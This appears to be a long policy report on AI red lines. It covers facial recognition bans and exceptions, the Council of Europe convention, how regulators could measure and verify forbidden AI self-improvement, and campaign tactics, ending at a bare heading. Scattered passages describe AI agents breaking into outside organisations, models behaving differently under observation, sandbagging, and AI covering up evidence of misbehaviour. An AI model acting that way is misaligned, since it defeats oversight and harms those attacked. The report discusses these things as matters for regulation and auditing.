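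In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the part of Hungary's child protection law that the march ban relied on. The case concerned restrictions on content about homosexuality and gender identity, not cameras. Péter Magyar's government replaced Orbán's in May. Police allowed the 2026 march, although the law used to ban the previous year's was still in force. A lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected that the change of government was the reason (Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*).

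Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports that parliament voted on 13 October 2026 to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the child protection law. It is not clear whether parliament has also withdrawn the wider power to use facial recognition, which is in a separate law. In June, rights groups had asked for that law to be restored to its earlier form, and then for a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. If the power remains, a future government could use it against another kind of march.

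The AI Act gave Hungarian campaigners a strong legal argument, but an election and a lawsuit on another issue seem to have protected marchers more than the Act did. The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over the facial recognition rules. It could have asked the Court of Justice for an urgent order suspending them, but it would first have had to argue that the system was live.

### The Council of Europe's convention

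The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted its Framework Convention on AI, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention.

Under Article 16, the convention's main provision on red lines, each member "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is binding but requires only an assessment, so a government that examines live facial recognition carefully and decides to allow it has complied.

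Britain and the EU have both signed the convention. The EU bans most live facial recognition by police, while Britain's Home Office promotes facial recognition as a technology that helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Ratifying the convention would not require either to change its policy.

Members do not have to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. For private companies, each member can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and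 the EU will meet its obligations through the AI Act. A company that operates in both Norway and Ukraine could therefore face different rules under the same treaty.

The convention is not yet in force either. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May (Council of Europe (2026)). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

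The treaty's drafters understandably kept its wording loose because they wanted countries with very different laws to join. A binding procedure may also lead to stricter rules later, and members will have to report regularly on what they have done, which could embarrass a government that has assessed nothing. But a treaty can create binding legal duties and still leave every important choice to its members, so campaigners who ask for a "binding" agreement need to specify what it should require governments to do.

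The Council of Europe's court has been firmer than its convention. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. Police had used facial recognition to find him, and he was fined for an administrative offence. The court held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society. Its reasoning would apply to marchers in Budapest whether or not the software was live. However, such judgments usually take years, and Russia had already left the Council of Europe.

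### The case for exceptions

Finding missing children is the most persuasive reason for an exception. If a nine-year-old disappears in a city whose stations handle 500,000 passengers a day, police could scan live footage from every station for the child's face. At an error rate of one in 100,000, officers would have five false alarms a day to check. Most passengers would probably accept that. Many would also accept a day of scanning if police had good evidence of a planned bombing.

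Exceptions can also be necessary to get a ban passed. A cross-party majority in the European Parliament voted for a total ban on live recognition, while national governments wanted exceptions for the police (Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*). Both had to approve the Act, so insisting on a total ban might have left police free to use live recognition wherever national law let them.

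Critics reply that cameras bought for rare emergencies stay in place afterwards. A city has to install the network before a child disappears, so police will have it all year. If the city spends €10 million on cameras that operate for three days a year, people will soon suggest using them more.

This objection is strongest against the exception for suspects. The search for a missing child in a given city eventually ends, as does the threat of an imminent attack, but police in any large city are always looking for someone suspected of murder, rape or drug trafficking. An exception for suspects can therefore operate permanently without anyone abusing it. A government that wants only the two emergency uses can permit those and leave out the exception for suspects.

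### When an exception swallows the rule

Two countries can word the exception for suspects identically and end up with very different levels of surveillance. In one, a judge lets police look for one suspect at one station for two days. If 100,000 people pass through daily, the cameras make 200,000 scans. In the other, police look for 300 suspects at 50 stations of that size for 30 days, and the cameras make 150 million scans. The AI Act requires police to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people, but it does not limit the number of approvals. With 300 approvals, a police force could recreate the watchlist in Birch.

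The difference depends first on who authorises each use. The Act requires authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Italy adds a prosecutor, but a prosecutor who wants the suspect caught is not very independent. Emergency approval could be another weak point, because a four-hour demonstration can be over long before the 24-hour limit for requesting authorisation. Police should not be able to use the emergency procedure for a march announced weeks earlier, since they had time to request authorisation beforehand. Crime prediction and emotion recognition need no such authorisation. The police force or employer decides for itself whether its system fits the exception, and has to defend that decision only if a regulator asks.

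The evidence required matters as much as who reviews it. The Act requires "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary and proportionate. A suspect's train ticket for a particular morning would meet that standard. A general belief that wanted people use railway stations should not, because it would justify cameras at every station. A judge also needs to know the system's error rate and whether officers could find the suspect another way.

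Approval also needs a fixed time limit. The Act limits each use to the time strictly necessary, but sets no maximum number of days. American wiretap orders last at most 30 days unless a judge renews them. A fixed limit is crude, but it means that police who want more time must explain why the first month of searching failed.

The public record is the weakest of the Act's safeguards. Police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, but these notices leave out sensitive operational data, and the police section of the EU database is closed to the public. The Commission is supposed to publish annual reports based on combined national figures. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, criticised the notification duty when the text emerged, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. Korff also warned that systems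 being tested in official trial schemes need neither a rights assessment nor registration, which could allow police to use them in an emergency.

Secrecy about a current search is reasonable, but it does not have to continue after the search ends. American courts publish a yearly report on criminal wiretaps that covers the offences, the length of each order and the resulting arrests. A similar report on facial recognition could list, for each police force, the number of approvals, refusals, faces scanned, false alarms and arrests. Readers could then see how many arrests 150 million scans had led to, and whether a judge had ever refused a request.

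## Whether countries can measure and verify the same line

A prohibition on a use of AI is easier to apply than a prohibition on a capability, because uses leave traces. Journalists can photograph a police camera, and a court can order the police to hand over a watchlist. A welfare agency that scores its claimants sends out rejection letters, and some of the people who receive them complain. But an AI system can have a dangerous ability for months without using it, and hardly anyone outside an AI company can see what the company's newest model is able to do.

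To enforce a line on capability or behaviour, a government needs a definition of what is forbidden, a test that detects it, a threshold for passing, and a tester whom other countries trust. Two states can adopt the same wording and still disagree about any of these. All four are difficult for a ban on AI that improves itself without human direction.

### From a sentence to a finding

A red line against AI self-improvement without human direction must define both "improvement" and "direction." Claude already writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Most people would not call that crossing the line, because engineers still choose what to build.

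Suppose an AI system proposes forty experiments overnight. A researcher approves them all in twenty minutes, or thirty seconds each, and the system runs them and uses the results to train its successor. The company has complied if direction means authorisation, but it has probably crossed the line if direction means that people understand the research and choose its course. The Future Society reports the same difficulty with weapons, where an inspector cannot easily tell a careful review from a rubber stamp.

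To test for self-improvement, a regulator could give the system research tasks and see how many it completes. Anthropic does this, but its best tests of this kind have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a good model from a much better one. Researchers at METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, also report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

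Asking staff how much AI helps them is cheaper but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

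Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer the speed-up from how much code Anthropic produces, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Writing code is only part of research. If researchers spend half their time on it and AI makes that half instant, their research can go at most twice as fast, however much code they produce.

The most thorough attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked mainly at how quickly the company's models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates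 from 1.1 to 2.9.

It is also hard to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version, the company was less certain and called it "plausible" that it had passed that mark, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Speed limits are arbitrary thresholds too, but they work because the driver's speedometer and the police radar roughly agree.

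Even a tester who sees the private evidence may not be able to determine whether a model has crossed a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How two honest regulators could disagree

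Suppose Alder and Birch, two of the imaginary countries with facial recognition laws, sign a treaty on self-improving AI. They agree that a company crosses the line when its rate of progress doubles, and they examine the same company, with figures like those METR published. The best estimate is that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval that runs up to 2.8. In Alder the regulator has to prove a violation, so it closes the case because the best estimate is below 2. In Birch the developer has to prove that the factor is below 2. It can't, because the interval extends above 2, so Birch orders it to stop. Neither regulator has made a mistake or shown favouritism. They reach different results because their countries put the burden of proof on different parties.

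Other reasonable choices would give other results:

| How the regulator reads the evidence | Figure to compare with 2 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate from the company's own models | 1.9 | Not crossed |
| Best estimate from all developers' models | 1.4 | Not crossed |
| Only the part of the speed-up that AI caused | About 1.7 | Not crossed |
| Developer must rule out a crossing | Up to 2.8 | Crossed |

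METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The figure of 1.7 follows from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR calls that guess substantially uncertain.

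Regulators can also reach different conclusions because they assess models at different times. METR's review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. By that estimate, if Alder used the July evidence and Birch tested the models available in November, Birch would be judging models that could complete tasks roughly twice as long.

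### Attempts at a common line, from Beijing to London

IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published five red lines after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
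- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The first line is stricter than the Global Call's version. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so the researcher who approved forty experiments in twenty minutes would probably not satisfy it. It also covers an AI system that builds a new one of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid the line by calling the improved version a separate product. The line on deception protects the tests, because a model that performed badly on purpose would make every other measurement worthless.

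But the statement contains no numbers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depended on how large a loss counts as "serious".

IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. Birch's law works the same way, and as is usually the case, whoever carries the burden loses when the evidence is unclear. The rule would make findings more consistent only if every country adopted it and agreed on how much proof is enough.

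Governments and companies took up thresholds two months later, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. They promised to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month, METR listed eight companies with such policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

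In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU had also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris summit produced none. The Seoul promises therefore led to several sets of thresholds, each written by the company it was meant to restrain.

Experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025, tried to be more specific. The session on red lines included 76 people from 16 countries, among them staff of frontier companies and government safety institutes. According to The Future Society, they discussed banning AI systems from updating their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in real time and from learning continuously while in use. The idea had notable support but not full consensus.

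A regulator can check for a technique more easily than for a rate of progress. But this ban would miss an AI system that trains a separate successor, as in the example of the forty experiments. It would also catch a harmless spam filter that learns from every message its users flag.

The experts also suggested that regulators begin by checking whether companies follow the limits they have already published. That could start immediately, though regulators would then hold each company to a different standard.

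### Companies still judge themselves

Google and Anthropic have reported different results against their own thresholds for AI-accelerated research. The documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, a filing for prospective investors, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

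Under Anthropic's policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up can count. Including expected speed-ups makes sense because an early warning should come before the event. But a regulator cannot test a forecast as it can test a model, and a country that counted only observed speed-ups would have recorded no crossing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic is further ahead than Google in automating research or just quicker to acknowledge its progress.

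Independent evaluators have begun to check such judgements. For its autumn assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models. Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

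The terms for publishing such work have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave up that veto over METR's reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators*.

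Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A customer in San Francisco might accept METR's word, but the Chinese government probably would not if it had to decide whether to halt its own laboratories.

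### The EU's first test of its powers

METR has to ask developers for access to their models, but the European Commission can require it. Under powers the Commission gained in August, its AI Office can require information about general-purpose models and access to them, order developers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a large company, that is less than half the maximum fine for a prohibited practice such as using AI to read employees' emotions.

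The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see what they tested. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past year. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

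The EU therefore has a tester with real powers, but no legal definition of forbidden self-improvement and no threshold for it. Developers of the most advanced models must address loss of control, among other risks, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the code of practice that most of these developers have signed lets each company decide which risks are acceptable and explain why. Much of the AI Office's job is to check whether a company's own standard is reasonable and whether the company follows it.

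The EU AI Office has few people to evaluate models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 staff. If each evaluation needed as many people as METR's assessment, 36 people could carry out about fourteen at once, provided they did nothing else. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improvement on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

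The AI Office prefers to talk to companies before it uses its powers. By early September it had sent its first formal requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It did not name the recipients, and it sent no requests to some developers it was already in close contact with, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Relying on informal contact saves work but makes it hard for outsiders to check that the office treats all developers alike.

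The EU's first hard case concerns two similar escapes, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

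The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing before release. The Commission may reply that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This dispute matters for self-improvement because a system would design its successor inside the company, before any release. If the lawyers are right, EU inspectors could examine the finished model but would have no say over how it was developed.

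### What the proposed checks would catch

Shared tests are the most modest proposal. If Alder and Birch set the same tasks under the same conditions, they would at least start from the same score. The experts in London wanted standards bodies, regulators and safety institutes to develop such tests together. But a test misses any ability its tasks do not require, and a developer who knows the tasks can train a model to pass them. Keeping the tasks secret helps, though governments must then decide which other governments may see them. Some models have also behaved differently when they detected observation, according to The Future Society. A shared test would be as vulnerable to this as a national one.

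Under mutual recognition, countries would accept evaluations by each other's approved institutes. Ghana could then rely on a British or Korean evaluation instead of hiring its own inspectors. The weakness is that a mistake by one institute would affect every country relying on it. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and most other regulators relied on the American certification. After the second fatal crash, in 2019, they grounded the aircraft, and the European regulator did its own review before letting it fly again.

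AI companies might also take their models to the most lenient institute. As a remedy, IDAIS proposes giving developers access to world markets only if an international audit finds that their home country's rules meet a common standard.

Incident reports can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test for, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The experts in London hoped to use such reports to refine existing red lines and identify new ones. The reports would be less useful for self-improvement, which need not harm anyone. A company whose AI had doubled the speed of its research might consider that a success. Investigators also depend on accurate records, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

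Embedded auditors, who work inside a company for months, have the best chance of noticing self-improvement because they can watch how the research is done. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. But auditors who depend on a company's invitation see only what it chooses to show them, and after a year in its office they may come to share its assumptions.

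Licensed verifiers would have a firmer legal position. Under a proposal discussed in London, governments would set the safety requirements, state-licensed private organisations would check whether developers met them, and a developer that failed could lose its permission to operate. But if developers chose and paid their own verifiers, the verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities.

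Unlike the others, an international body could settle the dispute between Alder and Birch by giving both one interpretation. In their September 2026 appeal, the leaders asked states to explore such a body, and the civil society statement that followed calls for one with enforcement powers. The body would still depend on what states declare. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The agency later obtained wider inspection rights, but only in countries that agree to them.

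For self-improving AI, the most promising arrangement is probably embedded auditors who work for an international body and move between companies. They would see the research, and the international body could make them all apply the same definition. Governments and companies are more likely to resist this arrangement than any other.

### Secrecy and national security

Companies will object that inspections expose trade secrets, and governments will object that they expose national secrets. The experts in London expected both objections. Both have some merit, because a model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies it has most of the product. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

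Similar fears have stopped inspections before. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for it, partly because it thought inspectors might learn too much about its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

Supporters of inspection can point to the chemical weapons ban, whose inspectors visit commercial factories. During the treaty's most intrusive inspections, the host may cover equipment and log off computers unrelated to the treaty, as long as it answers the inspectors' questions another way. The EU has similar safeguards for AI. Its outside experts must keep what they learn confidential, and a company under investigation can see other firms' secrets in the case file only through named outside lawyers and specialists.

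Some checks reveal hardly any secrets. Before a test, a developer could publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model's file. If the developer later changed the file, the code would no longer match. A matching code can prove that the developer released the model it gave the testers, but not that it gave them its best one. Cloud providers could also report large computing jobs to help regulators find undeclared training runs. This would work better for huge training runs than for the small experiments in which an AI system might discover a more efficient method.

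These replies are much weaker for military laboratories. The AI Act does not cover them, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's experts inside. Countries could limit a treaty to commercial developers, who build most of the leading models, but a government could then move the forbidden research into its defence ministry.

At first, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on spy satellites instead of inspectors to verify limits on nuclear missiles. In their 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites can also count data centres, but they cannot show whether the AI inside is designing its successor.

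## Which campaign tactics have secured prohibitions

Governments and companies seldom give up a use of AI unprompted. The best-documented campaigns and cases are the American city bans on facial recognition, the European campaign against biometric mass surveillance, limits that companies set on their own products, two lawsuits, and the EU's new ban on nudification apps. For each, this section describes who came under pressure, what started the campaign, which tactics worked, what campaigners won and conceded, and whether the result lasted and spread.

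### City bans on facial recognition

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition, and Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, passed similar bans that summer. Until then, American communities that debated a surveillance technology had almost always adopted it, with promises of oversight. Catherine Crump, who runs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never seen communities halt one before.

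The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been promoting city laws on surveillance oversight since 2016, and San Francisco's ban was one clause in such a law. No local scandal set off the campaign. The ACLU also had memorable evidence from a 2018 test that cost $12.33, in which Amazon's Rekognition software compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80 percent, which was lower than it advised for police. That criticism is fair, but a police department could also have left the default unchanged.

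Many of the later bans followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, although it did not involve facial recognition. A few weeks later, newspapers reported that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because software had matched him with a shoplifter. Governing cites a lawyer at EFF who counted five Black men whom police had falsely arrested after such errors between 2020 and 2022. Campaigners elsewhere told Williams's story, but Detroit renewed its software contract that September. Its police accepted firm limits only in 2024, when the city settled his lawsuit.

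In New Orleans, a false denial by the police helped the campaign against facial recognition. The police had told activists for months that they did not use the technology. When the activists learned otherwise, they pushed a ban through the city council in December 2020, according to Vice.

Councils often conceded exemptions. ARTICLE 19 lists bans that exempt missing-person searches, information that officials receive unintentionally, or even criminal investigations. The last exemption defeats most of the purpose of a ban on police use. Pittsburgh's rule had such wide loopholes that one councillor called it "irrelevant". Portland, Oregon, instead extended its ban to private businesses, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*.

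Police also found ways around the bans. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that some departments said they could still use the technology. One way is to ask a neighbouring force to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Austin's police had received results from at least 13 such searches since their city's ban, and that San Francisco's had requested at least five.

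Some bans did not last long. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) attributes this to rising crime and more lobbying by the technology's developers. Homicide reports in New Orleans were 67 percent higher over two years than over the previous two, and the police chief said officers needed the technology. The council restored it that summer with new "guardrails", according to Campus Safety's *Rising Murder Rate Prompts Reversal, Revision of Facial Recognition Bans* (2022). The crime figures were weak evidence against the ban, because killings also rose in cities that had never restricted facial recognition, but few councillors want to explain that to voters during a crime wave.

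Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and replaced the ban a year later. Carrier Management (2022) reports that the new law forbids live surveillance, does not let a match serve as probable cause for a warrant, and makes misuse a crime. Lashrecse Aird, the former legislator behind the original ban, said companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country.

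Even the looser New Orleans rules were not followed. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private camera network had been scanning passers-by against a watchlist and sending alerts to officers' phones.

New city bans largely stopped after 2021, and local campaigns have since targeted other tools. On 3 December 2026 the council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted to stop police using Flock's licence-plate cameras, but the mayor has promised a veto, according to The Providence Focal's *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers* (2026).

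### The European campaign against biometric mass surveillance

EDRi and its partners launched the Reclaim Your Face coalition in November 2020. It asked for more than the American campaigns did, calling on the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance by both police and companies. The timing was good because the European Commission was drafting its AI law, and The New York Times had exposed Clearview AI's scraping of faces earlier that year.

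The coalition's main public tactic, a European Citizens' Initiative, failed. It collected only about 80,000 of the one million signatures that would have obliged the Commission to respond formally.

Open letters seem to have done better. In January 2021, around 60 groups asked the Commission to put red lines in its draft law, and the April proposal included a ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions. The letter doesn't fully explain the ban, because the Commission had considered a temporary one before the campaign existed. In June, more than 170 organisations worldwide signed another letter asking for a complete ban. The EU's data protection authorities backed a general ban the same month. Their support probably carried more weight with legislators, because they were regulators with no campaign to run.

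The European Parliament then moved most of the way towards the campaign's position. In October 2021 it passed a non-binding resolution against automated recognition in public spaces by 377 votes to 248. In June 2023 it adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That text would have banned live recognition in public, without exceptions for the police, and emotion recognition in policing and border control. It would have allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

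Parliament lost most of this in three days of closed negotiations in December 2023. National governments, led by France, insisted on exceptions for their police. Parliament's negotiators wanted a deal before the June 2024 elections, which gave the governments an advantage. Technology companies also lobbied heavily on the Act, but mainly over general-purpose models. The campaign had put most of its visible effort into the Commission and Parliament, while the exceptions came from national ministries that negotiate in private.

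The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had four prohibitions, and the final Act had eight, with bans on face scraping and emotion recognition among the additions. ARTICLE 19's conclusion that even the most robust and coordinated advocacy produced no red lines in the Act is therefore too harsh. The campaign fell far short of its demands but made good progress from the first draft.

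The prohibition is still law, although Italy is already using its exceptions. Italian campaigners also won a national moratorium on facial recognition cameras in public places in December 2021, which exempted the police.

### Companies that limit their own products

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their facial recognition businesses within four days of each other. The protests after George Floyd's death prompted the announcements, but pressure on the companies had been building for two years. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst system misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Amazon employees and shareholders had also petitioned the company to stop selling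 its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police.

IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year. Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until there was a federal law governing the technology. ARTICLE 19 notes that the companies presented these halts as a chance for Congress to act. Congress has still not passed such a law.

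Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft banned American police from using one of its AI services for facial recognition. None of the three companies appears to have gone back to selling the technology openly to American police departments. However, in 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching, and in early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had started a project with Amazon's Rekognition. American police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview, NEC and Idemia, which had made no such promise. The halts probably did more to change the public debate than to reduce the number of facial recognition searches.

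In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon pressed the company to remove a limit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract in July 2025 to build military prototypes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

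Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defends two limits. He argues that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons because he considers today's models too unreliable, but he accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to defence, so this limit is closer to a moratorium than to a red line.

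The Pentagon said it had no plans to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the disagreement may have been about what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". More broadly, the Pentagon argued that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but he did not agree that his company had to supply the tools for all of them.

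OpenAI made its own deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. But the contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". American policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons outright, so this clause may forbid very little.

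OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It runs the models on its own cloud servers, which it says rules out installing them in a weapon. Its staff with security clearances can check how the department uses them. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. On 2 March the two sides added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, which was one of Amodei's main worries. The public row may have helped bring about this clause.

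Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether he could. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

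A single supplier's limit restrains a customer only until the customer finds another supplier, which took the Pentagon about six months. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic has kept its limits and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

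### Two lawsuits

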